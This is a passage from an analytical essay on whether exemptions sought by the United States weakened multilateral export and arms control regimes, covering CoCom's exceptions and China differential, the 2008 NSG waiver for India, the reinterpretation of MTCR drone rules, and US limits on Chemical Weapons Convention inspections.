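Two other explanations fit the 1950s better. The stricter controls on China had become largely futile, because China could get many of the goods by transshipment, often through the Soviet bloc. The CIA estimated that reducing the China controls to the Soviet level would save China about $35 million a year in transport costs and inflated prices, when its trade with non-communist countries was nearly $1 billion. The allies were also giving up sales, while the controls made China's purchases only slightly more expensive.

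American leverage was also shrinking. In 1949 US aid to Western Europe came to almost $6.3 billion, more than three times the region's trade with Eastern Europe. By 1955 aid had fallen to $2.0 billion and that trade had grown to about $2.5 billion. The Battle Act, a US law, allowed Washington to cut off aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods, but Washington never did. The president could avoid a cut-off by declaring that it would harm US security, and a CoCom-approved exception gave him grounds to do so. OTA therefore cautions against taking the absence of penalties as proof that nobody broke the rules.

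American leverage also varied by ally. In 1962 the United States got NATO to ban sales of large-diameter steel pipe to the Soviet bloc, because it knew Britain would not agree to the ban in CoCom. West Germany, over which Washington had the most influence, made its firms cancel contracts they had already signed. Britain, Italy and Japan kept selling similar pipe, and the Soviet oil pipeline was finished about a year late.

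In June 1957, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff worried that concessions on China would lead to concessions on the Soviet Union, as Gray recounts in *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America*. CoCom cut its main list from 181 items in March 1958 to 118 in July. The cut fits their concern, but CoCom had made a larger one in 1954, before it conceded anything on China.

### The strictest member asks for the most

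Lind and Mastanduno, drawing on Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* (1992), consider the 1960s CoCom's best period. On their account, the members settled on a narrow embargo of militarily significant goods. The United States put the alliance's unity first, generally accepted the shorter list its partners wanted, and negotiated with them over enforcement. It led both by asking its partners for less and by keeping strict controls at home.

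In 1967 the members approved exceptions worth $11 million. The total reached $62 million in 1970, $124 million in 1972 and $214 million in 1977, a roughly elevenfold rise after adjusting for inflation. The number of approvals averaged about 500 a year in 1971–73, peaked at 1,646 in 1975, and fell to 1,035 by 1978. Lind and Mastanduno write that exceptions ran into the thousands every year during détente, the easing of tension with the Soviet Union, but OTA's counts are lower.

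OTA published the following figures on requests and on the value of those approved:

| Year | Requests by the United States | Requests by other members | Refused | Value approved | US share of value approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 567 | 813 | 12 | $119 million | No figure |
| 1975 | 798 | 1,000 | 22 | $185 million | No figure |
| 1976 | 457 | 600 | 36 | $162 million | 44% |
| 1977 | 419 | 668 | 31 | $214 million | 26% |

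OTA gives two figures for approvals in 1977, 886 and 836. The correct figure must be 836, because it adds up with the 31 refusals, 44 withdrawals and 176 pending cases to the total of 1,087 requests. On that basis, the United States received 43 per cent of approvals that year, and its share in the other years was close to half. It made about two-fifths of the requests.

The American share of exceptions was smaller by value than by number, because the average exception for another member in 1977 was worth about twice as much as the average American one. Counting requests therefore exaggerates the American share of the leakage. Value is an imperfect measure too, since a cheap machine can matter a great deal. The Nixon administration let an American firm, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union precision machines for making ball bearings, which probably helped it improve its missile guidance.

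The members refused 101 requests in these four years, none of them American. In 1977 the United States objected to 30 of the 31 requests that failed, while asking for more exceptions than any other member. The other members had the same right to veto but chose not to use it against American requests.

One innocent explanation for the American requests is that the country with the best computers would have had the most reason to ask, whatever its attitude to the embargo. Computers made up most of the approved value, and American firms were often the preferred or only suppliers. OTA puts the computer share in 1977 at 63 per cent, although dividing its computer total by its overall total gives 79 per cent.

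American requests and those of other members rose together in 1975 and fell together in 1976. In 1977 American requests fell by 8 per cent and the others' rose by 11 per cent. If the American requests had set a precedent, the others' should have risen after them, probably with a delay. The pattern looks more like a response to the same events, such as Soviet and East European buying, than like other members copying the United States. But four years are too few to settle the matter, and the breakdown by country starts in 1971, after the value had jumped from $19 million to $62 million in a single year.

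Détente is the strongest rival explanation, because it affected every member at once. The loss of American leverage over the allies cannot explain much of this later rise, because US aid had dwindled long before 1967.

### What the allies complained about

In 1979, OTA gathered the views of officials and businessmen in West Germany, France and Japan. It warned that its account was impressionistic and was not based on a representative sample, but it found the answers strikingly uniform.

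The Germans thought CoCom was necessary, and some believed Japan would be less careful without it. They wanted a shorter industrial list and complained mainly about American delays and unpredictability. In July 1978 President Carter refused a licence for an American computer meant for the Soviet news agency TASS, then reversed the decision in April 1979, which bewildered officials in Bonn. The French also criticised the refusal, even though a French firm eventually won the contract. One French official said that "when the real interests of a country are concerned, CoCom doesn't matter". Others suspected members of blocking sales of any technology they had not yet developed themselves, then changing their minds once they had.

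The Japanese government had been more willing to follow the American lead, and the CoCom list gave it a convenient reason to refuse Chinese requests for militarily useful goods. OTA saw little support in Japan for tighter controls, and thought the Japanese might come to see American behaviour in CoCom as a way of protecting American markets. Gong (2025), in *Computers for China*, a study based on government archives, found that Japanese officials already regretted in the late 1970s that the United States and Britain put diplomatic goals ahead of CoCom's procedures. Japan decided to accept this calmly while appealing to the others to follow the rules.

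European officials accused the United States of hypocrisy for scolding them as too commercial while applying for more exceptions than anyone else. This is direct evidence of the sense of unfairness that reciprocity depends on, but much weaker evidence that resentment changed their licensing. To explain why they were inclined to sell non-military technology, officials mostly argued that the Soviet Union could buy the equivalent elsewhere, and they did not single out American suppliers.

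America's allies were angrier about its overreach in controlling re-exports than about its exceptions. A French firm that wanted to resell an American component had to apply to Washington for a licence, as if it were an American company. *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* reports that a US National Academies panel heard strong opposition to these rules in every country it visited in the mid-1980s. The Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) records the same complaint across Europe.

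The National Academies panel also found that foreigners often saw the large number of US requests as an attempt to get into the market first, while Americans saw it as proof that their country followed the rules and others shipped without asking. The panel looked for evidence that the United States had used exceptions for unfair commercial advantage and found none. The American interpretation has some support. French firms sold semiconductor technology to Poland, and in 1972 a French exporter used a Swiss subsidiary to sell China an instrument for tracking missiles. Sales like these do not appear in the exceptions figures, so a member that ignored the procedure could look more compliant than one that used it.

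### Did CoCom decay because it grew?

Lind and Mastanduno argue that export control regimes tend to weaken because they expand. Members begin with a short list of military technologies, and the leading member then pushes to add more. Civilian and military industries share technology, so almost any advanced product can look dangerous. Governments also use controls to punish a rival's conduct, and politicians accuse one another of being soft. As the list grows, allied firms lose more sales and officials have more licences to check, so enforcement weakens and some members defect.

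Most of the pressure to expand CoCom's controls came from Washington. In 1976 a Defense Department task force recommended controlling design and manufacturing know-how as well as finished products. The department then drew up a list of critical technologies in fifteen broad areas, including computer networks, software and sensors. Allied governments replied that they lacked the legal authority to control know-how.

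Exceptions rose steeply while the common list got slightly shorter, going from 156 items in 1969 to 149 in 1976. The list had peaked at 285 items in January 1952. But the number of items is a poor guide to how much trade they restrict, because an entry covering computers catches more machines each year as computers improve and spread. Members could drop an item only by unanimous vote, so one objection could keep an outdated control in place. The National Academies panel thought this led governments to nominally support controls they no longer believed in and then enforce them laxly. The unanimity rule would also have increased demand for exceptions, since they were the only lawful way to sell goods that should have come off the list.

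American exceptions cannot have been the immediate cause of the best-known violation. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, the members agreed to allow no more exceptions for embargoed exports to the Soviet Union. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines without CoCom's approval. A Leningrad shipyard used the machines to make quieter submarine propellers. American intelligence analysts discovered the new propellers in 1987, and by then NATO was struggling to track the submarines.

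The French government defended the earlier sales that changed Toshiba Machine's mind by claiming that the machines were only "slightly above" the permitted limits, that détente had been "in vogue", and that CoCom "did not work very well". American policy may have influenced the French indirectly, since Washington had promoted détente and approved machine tool sales of its own. But the French did not cite an American exception to justify the sales.

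Much of the leakage bypassed the members' decisions. A deputy director of the CIA estimated in 1982 that Soviet intelligence services had obtained about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. These services bribed officials, set up dummy companies and placed agents in Western firms. Those routes would have stayed open even if the leader had given up all its exceptions.

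### Favouring China, and the end of CoCom

The German officials who spoke to OTA in 1979 feared that CoCom might disintegrate if it introduced a new China differential, this time in China's favour. They thought the organisation depended on treating all communist countries equally. French officials agreed that special treatment for China would make a mockery of the security interests CoCom was supposed to protect.

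The members had already removed most of a second, milder differential. In 1969 they had simplified licensing for 42 items going to the Soviet Union but not for the same items going to China, and by March 1975 the difference applied only to computers. Members competed hard for Chinese orders. France pressed Washington for more than a year to let it sell China the Cyber 172, a powerful American-designed computer, for oil exploration, and won approval in October 1976. When the United States asked CoCom to approve an IBM computer for China in 1978, Japan objected that most of the machine came from IBM's Japanese subsidiary and that Japan should make the request.

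Washington then began to favour China openly. In February 1979 the State Department adopted a policy of asking allies to discuss sensitive sales to China with it bilaterally, at the highest political level, and to keep any special arrangements out of CoCom. In March 1980, after the invasion of Afghanistan, it instead asked CoCom to treat China more favourably than the Soviet Union. Gong found that Norway and the Netherlands quickly supported the proposal. France wanted approval for three of its own pending licences, and Japan wanted careful safeguards. Denmark, Portugal and the Netherlands insisted that no other destination receive the same treatment, so they evidently took the risk of a precedent seriously.

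In 1985 ministers approved a faster procedure for exceptions for exports to China. That year, according to Gray, 95 per cent of American licence applications to CoCom concerned China. The United States was again the heaviest user of an exemption it had promoted, and this tested the Germans' prediction.

CoCom held together despite a bitter dispute in 1982 over American sanctions on the Soviet gas pipeline. In the early and mid-1980s its members added robotics, semiconductor manufacturing equipment and certain machine tools to the control list, admitted Spain, and settled a ten-year argument over computers by lifting controls on the less powerful ones. The National Academies panel concluded that the United States could rely on CoCom with much more confidence than a few years earlier.

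The German prediction probably failed because the preference for China was closer to a waiver than to a unilateral carve-out. Every member could use it, and French, British and Japanese firms were eager to, so no follower had to give up Chinese sales that the leader was making. The waiver also applied to only one buyer, which all the members now considered less threatening than the Soviet Union. American officials nonetheless kept China on the list of controlled destinations because they feared removing it would encourage allies to weaken controls on the Soviet Union too.

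The allies may have become stricter towards the Soviet Union out of reciprocity, because the United States, which had requested the most exceptions for Soviet sales, stopped requesting them in 1980. They may also have become stricter because the invasion of Afghanistan made the Soviet threat seem greater to all of them. Since the invasion also prompted the American change of policy, we cannot separate the two explanations using CoCom's history.

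Members postponed further relaxation for China after the Tiananmen Square killings in 1989 but kept the existing preference. A British government file from the Hong Kong Department (1992) describes it as still in force, under the name "Green Line". By then the Soviet Union had broken up, and the United States was proposing to end China's advantage by giving the former Soviet republics better treatment.

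In late 1993 the members accepted an American proposal to close CoCom, according to the House Select Committee's *U.S. Export Policy Toward the PRC*. They dissolved it in March 1994 and agreed to continue the controls at each country's discretion until they had a replacement. CoCom had outlasted American aid, détente and two China differentials, mainly because its members shared an adversary and gave up little by complying. European and Japanese officials told OTA in 1979 that without CoCom they would still restrict military exports, and that they expected their sales of other technology to rise only modestly because the Soviet bloc had little to offer in payment.

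## Waivers and reinterpretations: nuclear trade with India and armed drones

In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) exempted India from its main condition for nuclear trade. The United States had asked for the waiver, and no member blocked it. In 2020 the United States eased the strictest rule of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) for its own drone makers, after failing for three years to persuade the other members to change the text.

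Any NSG member could use the Indian waiver, just as any CoCom member could use the preference for China. CoCom survived that episode largely intact, partly because the country it disadvantaged, the Soviet Union, had no supporter among the members. But the NSG included China, which had joined in 2004 and supported India's rival, Pakistan.

### The condition India could not meet

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting, to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Until 1992, an NSG member could sell a reactor to a country outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as long as the IAEA safeguarded that reactor. The buyer could run other plants for weapons without inspection. In 1992, prompted by the United States, the members adopted full-scope safeguards, a condition they had first discussed in 1977. A supplier may now sell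 reactors, fuel and other specially designed nuclear goods to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if the IAEA safeguards all of that state's nuclear activities.

India's 1974 test came after the NPT's 1967 cut-off, so the NSG treats India as a non-nuclear-weapon state. India could not meet the NSG's condition of full-scope safeguards without giving up its weapons. Hibbs (2016) explains in *Toward a Nuclear Suppliers Group Policy* that the members wanted this condition to underline the NPT's importance before its parties decided in 1995 whether to extend it indefinitely. An exemption would give India the trade that other states had earned by renouncing nuclear weapons.

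The guidelines let members complete deals they had made before the rule and supply goods "deemed essential for the safe operation of existing facilities". Russia used both exceptions before the United States sought any exemption for India. It sold India power reactors under a 1988 agreement, and when the United States asked for proof that the agreement had included a commercial contract, Russia provided none and went ahead. In 2001 it used the safety exception to send fuel to two American-supplied reactors at Tarapur. Nearly every member thought this violated the guidelines, according to *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2017), and Russia suspended the supply in 2004.

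So a major supplier was already bending the rule while the leading member was defending it, and the American carve-out cannot have caused that. But in July 2005 the United States announced that it would seek nuclear trade with India. In 2006 Russia invoked the safety clause again, for the same reactors, and met little opposition. Neither the guidelines nor India's safeguards had changed. The obvious difference was that the United States now wanted India to have nuclear fuel. It could not easily lead objections to a Russian exemption while preparing to request a much larger one. This is only one pair of shipments, but it suggests that a carve-out can weaken the leading member's leverage before anyone has granted it.

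### How Washington won the waiver

In the joint statement of 18 July 2005, the United States promised to change its own law and to work with its allies to adjust the international regimes. India promised to separate its civilian and military nuclear facilities and put the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards. It also promised to sign an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, to bring its export controls into line with the NSG's and MTCR's, and to continue its moratorium on testing. Congress passed the necessary law in December 2006, and the two governments finished negotiating a bilateral agreement in July 2007. The IAEA's board approved India's safeguards in August 2008, but the NSG still had to give its approval.

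The United States had considered proposing criteria for India to meet, but instead it joined France and Russia, which also hoped to sell India reactors, in insisting on an exception for India alone, without criteria. Criteria would have constrained India, but they would also have shown Pakistan how to qualify.

The NSG's members failed to agree on the waiver at their first meeting, in late August. *India and non-proliferation export control regimes* (Sood, 2018), an account by a former Indian diplomat, names Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland as the states that wanted more conditions. India had told Washington it would accept none. American and Indian leaders telephoned the reluctant governments, and on 5 September India's foreign minister publicly restated the country's non-proliferation commitments. The six states then withdrew their reservations.

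China proposed no amendments but insisted that the Nuclear Suppliers Group address the six countries' concerns. President Hu Jintao declined a call from India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, but spoke to President Bush. The Chinese delegation then said it would be absent from the decisive session, which let the waiver pass without China having to support it or block it alone. The group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008) records only that members discussed an American draft and adopted the result by consensus. The pressure left some resentment, and in 2011 several members urged Washington not to use the same methods to get India into the group.

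Under the waiver, members may sell reactors, fuel and other listed goods to India's safeguarded civilian programme, and must notify one another of these transfers at each plenary meeting. The text lists the testing moratorium among the Indian commitments on which members based their decision, but it does not say what happens if India breaks it. Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) drew attention to this gap at the time. The group could revoke the waiver only by consensus, so any member that wanted to keep selling could block it. This makes a waiver, despite its formal legitimacy, harder to undo than a government's own reinterpretation of a rule, which that government can withdraw at any time.

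### Chinese reactors for Pakistan

China had been supplying Pakistan's nuclear programme for decades before it joined the NSG. When it joined, it told the other members which projects it would continue under its existing agreement with Pakistan. These included work on the reactors at Chashma, heavy water and safety services for an older power plant at Karachi, and fuel for two research reactors. It did not mention any further power reactors.

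| Reactor | China's 2004 statement to the NSG | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| Chashma 1 | Fuel and lifetime support | Operating since 2000 |
| Chashma 2 | Declared, under construction | Operating since 2011 |
| Chashma 3 and 4 | Not mentioned | Agreements signed in 2009, disclosed to the NSG in 2010 |
| Karachi 2 and 3 | Not mentioned | Announced in 2013, construction began in 2015 and 2016 |
| Chashma 5 | Not mentioned | Announced in 2013 |

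China justified the new reactors as it had the old ones, by claiming that an earlier commitment to Pakistan covered them. Hibbs (2024), in *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?*, reports China's claim that it concluded all the supply agreements before 1992. Sood describes a slightly different claim, that the 2004 understanding covered the projects and China had merely not mentioned them. The United States has formally contested the claim since 2010, but China has never shown the other members a contract.

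Sood believes the Indian waiver emboldened China to announce these projects. The best evidence is a 2006 remark by Pakistani officials that China intended to export more reactors but would not announce the sales until India and the United States had approved their own agreement. China evidently expected the American exemption to reduce objections to its own sales. But the remark also shows that China was already planning the sales two years before the waiver.

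China had strong reasons to sell to Pakistan regardless of the Indian waiver. Its state nuclear company wanted a record as an exporter. Pakistan was also a key partner in China's trade and infrastructure programme and was offering the Chinese navy access to ports on the Arabian Sea. China did not cite the Indian waiver to defend the sales. If it had been following the American precedent, we would expect it to ask for a waiver for Pakistan or to claim that the Indian one implied the same treatment. Instead, it argued that an old bilateral agreement exempted the sales, as Russia had done when selling reactors to India, and like Russia it refused to produce the contract.

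The waiver more plausibly affected the other members' willingness to object. They complained about the Tarapur fuel before Russia suspended supply in 2004. Many members also objected to China's reactors in Pakistan, but the group as a whole no longer actively pursues the matter, and China has kept building. A government that had approved reactor sales to India was in a weak position to condemn sales to Pakistan on the ground that it has nuclear weapons and is outside the NPT, because the same is true of India. Some members may also have decided that the sales did little harm. The IAEA safeguards the reactors themselves, and officials from member governments say they are broadly confident that no supplier would willingly sell to a proliferator.

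Reciprocity also played some part. While members debated the American proposal, China asked them to decide on the basis of "non-discrimination", which many took to mean equal consideration for Pakistan. China did not get this, and then increased its trade with Pakistan anyway. The futility channel does not explain the Chinese sales, because Pakistan gained no reactors from India's imports.

### What India accepted in return

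Defenders of the waiver argue that India, a nuclear-armed state, was never going to join the NPT, and that without the waiver it would have had fewer safeguards and no formal obligations to suppliers. Under the arrangement, India separated its civilian and military nuclear facilities, accepted a new IAEA safeguards agreement for the civilian ones, and promised not to transfer enrichment or reprocessing technology, which can produce material for weapons, to countries that lack it. It then aligned its export controls with the regimes' lists and joined the MTCR in 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2017 and the Australia Group in 2018.

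Part of this would probably have happened without the waiver. India had been tightening its export controls since the 1990s, and in 2005 it passed a law against the spread of weapons of mass destruction, prompted by UN Security Council Resolution 1540. The safeguards also have gaps. Stewart and Sultan (2019), in *India, Pakistan and the NSG*, point out that India decides which facilities count as civilian. It also keeps some civilian facilities unsafeguarded, but can put them under temporary safeguards while they use foreign fuel. They conclude that, judged objectively, India and Pakistan are similarly placed as candidates for membership. That weakens the argument for the waiver as a reward for India's record. An official from one NSG government told Hibbs that India "has been difficult" inside the other regimes.

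The waiver also led to far less trade than its supporters and critics expected. India concluded cooperation agreements with at least ten supplier states. American and French firms planned twelve large reactors there, but none had materialised by late 2024. Hibbs reports that officials in the countries involved said the most significant obstacle was India's nuclear liability law, which exposed suppliers to claims after an accident, rather than India's absence from the NPT. Commercial competition helps explain why France and Russia backed the waiver, but it did not set off a race to sell to other countries outside the NPT.

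### The deadlock over membership

In 2010 the United States announced that it would support India's entry into all four export control regimes. India applied to the NSG in May 2016, and Pakistan applied about a week later, with China's encouragement. At the Seoul plenary that June, the members agreed only to keep discussing how states outside the NPT might take part (World Nuclear News, *No decision on India's NSG membership*, 2016).

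China led the opposition, arguing that the group should first agree on criteria for all applicants outside the NPT. By 2015 it had also said that it would not support India's entry while the United States kept China out of the MTCR. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand had long objected on principle. Sood attributes the contrast with 2008 to China's greater power and its new willingness to oppose India openly. The American government pressed other members hard in both years, so its declining influence may matter more than any resentment of the waiver. But the form of the 2008 decision helped opponents of India's entry, because they could point out that the members had already made one exception for India without setting a general standard.

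India's bid to join the NSG remains deadlocked. According to EurAsian Times (2026), the NSG has made no membership decisions since 2018, and China has in effect made India's entry conditional on Pakistan's. Jordan and Namibia are also waiting for decisions on their applications. India was still seeking support in June 2026, when The Tribune's *Slovakia reaffirms "constructive approach" for India's Nuclear Suppliers Group membership* reported on the Indian prime minister's visit to Bratislava.

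The NSG has otherwise held up better than the waiver's critics feared. Iceland, Mexico and Serbia joined after 2008. In 2011 the members tightened the rules on enrichment and reprocessing technology by requiring more intrusive safeguards in the buyer's country. The United States led that change, so it still had some leverage, although it had begun pressing for the change years before the waiver. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Chair's Statement* (2025), from that July's plenary, reaffirmed the guidelines and welcomed the growing number of states that follow them.

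The United States may now be exempting itself from the 2011 rule. In July 2026 it signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia that could allow Saudi Arabia to enrich uranium up to 20 per cent. The Arms Control Association's *From Rulemaker to Rulebreaker?* (2026) objects that the agreement does not require Saudi Arabia to adopt the Additional Protocol and limits extra safeguards to declared facilities involved in the cooperation. It is too early to know how other suppliers will respond. They have a clearer precedent than in 2008, because enrichment is the technology they most wanted to restrict and the United States had asked them to restrict it further.

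### Why the missile rules covered drones

The MTCR divides controlled items into two categories. Category I consists mainly of complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, along with their major subsystems. Members apply a "strong presumption to deny" exports of these items, whatever their purpose, and may approve them only on rare occasions. They may never export factories for making Category I items. Category II covers components, dual-use goods and less capable drones, whose export members consider case by case.

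*A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the regime's payload and range limits to a Pentagon working group in 1983. A specialist at a nuclear weapons laboratory estimated that the lightest warhead a new nuclear state was likely to build would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kilograms. The group based the range on distances in Korea, the most compact theatre where it expected such missiles to appear. The limits were therefore designed around a crude nuclear missile, but they also cover the Reaper, a slow American drone used for surveillance and air strikes. The regime exempts piloted fighter aircraft, though many can carry much heavier loads.

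The United States presented a paper on the problem to the other members in 2017. In March 2018 it proposed moving drones below a certain speed into Category II, with an agreed method of measuring speed and a definition of a cruise missile. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), the United States repeatedly revised the proposal to meet objections but never obtained the necessary consensus. *US MTCR reform and its implications for Australian industry and defence* (2025), from the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, says the consensus rule leaves any modernisation vulnerable to obstruction, particularly by Russia.

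On 24 July 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would treat a selected group of Category I drones as Category II if they flew no faster than 800 kilometres per hour. The text of the regime did not change. American officials argued that the old standard put American firms and allies at a disadvantage while China sold freely. According to *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* (Kimball, 2020), critics mainly worried that other producers of missiles and drones would sidestep the guidelines too.

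The Biden administration kept the policy and went further in January 2025, allowing more flexible review of Category I missiles, drones and space launchers for certain partners with strong export controls. On 15 September 2025 the second Trump administration said it would review requests for drones much as it reviews requests for fighter aircraft. An American official said the aim was to become "the premier drone provider instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China". *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) cites a Reuters report that the change would clear the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9s, the drone family that includes the Reaper. The United States had previously refused to sell the kingdom large armed drones. By November the manufacturer was discussing a sale of up to 130, according to Army Recognition's *General Atomics confirms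 talks with Saudi Arabia*, but the terms had not been settled.

Part of this relaxation may have been a return to the common rule rather than an exemption from it. *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform* (Wilson and Swope, 2025) argues that the United States had turned the presumption of denial into a flat policy of denial, which no other country adopted. The January 2025 guidance mostly looks like such a return, because it kept the presumption. The 2020 policy does not, because it removed the presumption for drones that the agreed text still places in Category I.

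### What the other members did

The critics expected other members to copy the United States, but there is little sign that they have. The American and Australian studies of the reform mention no other government adopting the 800-kilometre-per-hour limit or announcing its own reinterpretation. The Congressional Research Service's 2025 account of Category I drone exporters lists the United States, which has sold them to Britain, France, Germany and Italy, and cites reports about China and the United Arab Emirates. Neither country is an MTCR member, although China agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines. The Emirates denied producing or exporting such drones.

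Turkey has belonged to the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) since 1997, though articles about its drone industry sometimes treat it as an outsider. In July 2023 Saudi Arabia, which the United States had turned away as a buyer of large armed drones, agreed to buy the Turkish Akinci, a propeller drone that carries well over 500 kilograms. Three years earlier, Washington had declared that such drones no longer deserved a presumption of denial. That decision may have made the sale easier for Turkey to defend. But Turkey had built its drone industry for its own reasons, and without evidence that its officials relied on the American reading, the timing does little to show that the decision influenced the sale.

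Allied governments had good reason not to protest, because many of them want to buy weapons that the MTCR restricts, and a looser American policy helps them do so. Australia, Japan and the Netherlands have received American approval to buy Tomahawk cruise missiles, which are also Category I, and the Australian study recommends that Australian firms test the new policy by applying for more. In CoCom, by contrast, the allies often competed with American exporters, so they resented American exceptions.

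The regime's members also follow a "no undercut" policy, under which each refuses an export that another has refused. American refusals therefore used to restrict the other members' sales too. If the United States refuses fewer exports, the others have fewer refusals to respect, and the regime can become more permissive without any of them breaking or reinterpreting a rule. That effect would be hard to observe because members share their refusals confidentially.

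The clearest example of how one exemption can become the starting point for another comes from within the American government. In February 2018 Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned that relaxing the rule for drones could later justify relaxing it for conventionally armed missiles. The United States did so for selected partners seven years later. This is not erosion, because no other member was involved.

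### Had other sellers already overtaken the rule?

The United States justified its reinterpretation by arguing that the regime no longer stopped anyone from getting drones. CSIS argues that restrictions on American exports encouraged drone and missile industries in Turkey, South Korea and Israel and opened the market to China, whose drones come without Washington's conditions on use. The argument has force because China, which is outside the regime, was widely reported to be exporting large armed drones well before 2020.

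This argument is weaker for the market as a whole. The Turkish Bayraktar TB2, which Ukraine flew against Russia in 2022, carries about 150 kilograms, so the strictest MTCR rule never applied to it. Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a Washington research organisation, argued in 2020 that demand was moving towards smaller drones and that the new policy would not win markets China and Israel already dominated. Sales did not follow quickly after the American reinterpretation took effect in 2020. Breaking Defense (2025) reported in March that a deal to sell MQ-9Bs to the Emirates had been stuck for years because of a dispute over F-35 fighters.

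The argument also does not explain why a unilateral change was better than none. Under the 2018 proposal, every member would have used the same speed limit, method of measuring speed and definition of a cruise missile. By acting alone, the United States kept the freedom to sell but lost the common standard. Any other member can now choose a different threshold and call it a reasonable adjustment to technology. The United States also has less standing to complain when China sells the same class of drone, although earlier US complaints had not stopped China.

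The drone case therefore best supports the futility and competition channels, but they affected the leading member, the United States, which loosened its controls because others were already selling drones. There is no comparable evidence that its reinterpretation then led other members to loosen theirs. Members had also bent the rules before 2020, for instance by admitting Brazil, Ukraine and South Korea without requiring them to abandon offensive missile programmes.

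## Exemptions from inspection and withdrawals in arms control treaties

The Indian waiver and the American drone policy let suppliers sell more. Arms control treaties limit members' own weapons, so one member's exemption can directly threaten the others. An exemption can be partial, as when the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention and then limited inspections on its own territory, or complete, as when a state withdraws. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002, and five European states have recently left the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines.

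### What the convention requires

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and requires members to destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance. Its routine inspections cover sites that members have declared, including commercial chemical plants. If one member suspects another of cheating, it can also request a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not.

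Masahiko Asada writes in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (edited by Thakur and Haru, 2006) that a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council votes to stop it. That takes 31 votes, so members who abstain or stay away in effect support the inspection. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice and can keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. It may also cover equipment, remove papers and shut down computers, provided it makes every reasonable effort to show that what it hides is unrelated to the suspected violation. It may take account of its constitutional limits on searches, but it has no right to refuse the inspection.

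### Three limits in American law

The Chemical Weapons Convention does not allow reservations to its articles, so the US Congress wrote its exemptions into domestic law. It passed the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act* in October 1998, eighteen months after the treaty took effect.

The most far-reaching provision lets the president refuse an inspection of any American facility after finding that the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the ...". The other members never agreed to this self-judging exception, and Asada concludes that using it would breach the convention.

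The act also forbids inspectors to send samples taken in the United States to laboratories abroad. Inspectors carry their own equipment, but its software recognises only the chemicals the convention monitors, according to the Arms Control Association's *Recharging the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Identifying anything else will probably require one of the OPCW's designated laboratories. United Nations inspectors used this kind of laboratory analysis to prove that Iraq had put the nerve agent VX into weapons, which Iraq had long denied.

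The remaining limit in the American law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention reduces the number of industrial sites that companies must declare. The convention groups chemicals into schedules, with the most dangerous and least commercially useful in Schedule 1. Under the American law, a company need not report a mixture containing less than 10 per cent of a Schedule 2 chemical or less than 80 per cent of a Schedule 3 chemical, or accept a routine inspection because of it. In 2000 the convention's members agreed on a common cut-off of 30 per cent for Schedule 3 instead of the American 80.

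The Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry had already accepted the convention's own safeguards for secrets, but Congress insisted on the exemptions. Tucker's 2001 assessment, *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports that the Clinton administration accepted them in a deal with Senate leaders to secure ratification. The Senate approved the treaty five days before it took effect. If the Senate would otherwise have rejected the treaty, the other members gave up some verification to bring in the United States, one of the two largest holders of chemical weapons.

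### Which states followed

Before the law passed, Amy Smithson warned in *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* (Issues in Science and Technology, early 1998) that other countries would imitate its exemptions by refusing American requests for inspections or blocking the analysis of samples abroad.

India came closest to fulfilling the prediction. In August 2000, 22 months after the American act, its parliament passed *The Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000*, which lets the government refuse an inspection of a chemical weapons production facility if it considers the inspection to be against India's national security or economic interests. This covers fewer sites than the American provision, which applies to any facility, but also allows refusal on economic grounds. The Indian act, in the text published by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, also bans sending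 samples to laboratories outside India, in wording close to the American rule's.

The similarity is good evidence that India followed a precedent, because its drafters are unlikely to have arrived independently at both a security veto and a ban on exporting samples. It is weaker evidence that India would otherwise have accepted unrestricted inspections, because Indian diplomats were already wary of challenge inspections, which they compared to entering someone else's house. India has not used its law to keep inspectors out generally. Its National Authority reports that chemical weapons inspections took place on schedule, and a company that refuses, delays or obstructs an inspection commits an offence.

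Other governments did not go as far. Tucker wrote in 2001 that India and Russia had both begun steps to duplicate the American provisions. In early 2004 the Arms Control Association said that Russia, China, India and some American allies were still threatening to do so, but that the exemptions had otherwise caused "remarkably little fuss". India had passed its law by then but did not bring it into force until July 2005. The threats may have been meant to press Washington to repeal its exemptions.

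Other states could also cite the American law when the United States accused them of violations. At the convention's first review conference in 2003, the United States accused Iran of stockpiling chemical weapons. Iran denied it and, citing the American law, accused the United States of violating the convention. Iran would presumably have denied the charge anyway, but the law made its counter-accusation harder to dismiss.

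### The European refusal of 1999

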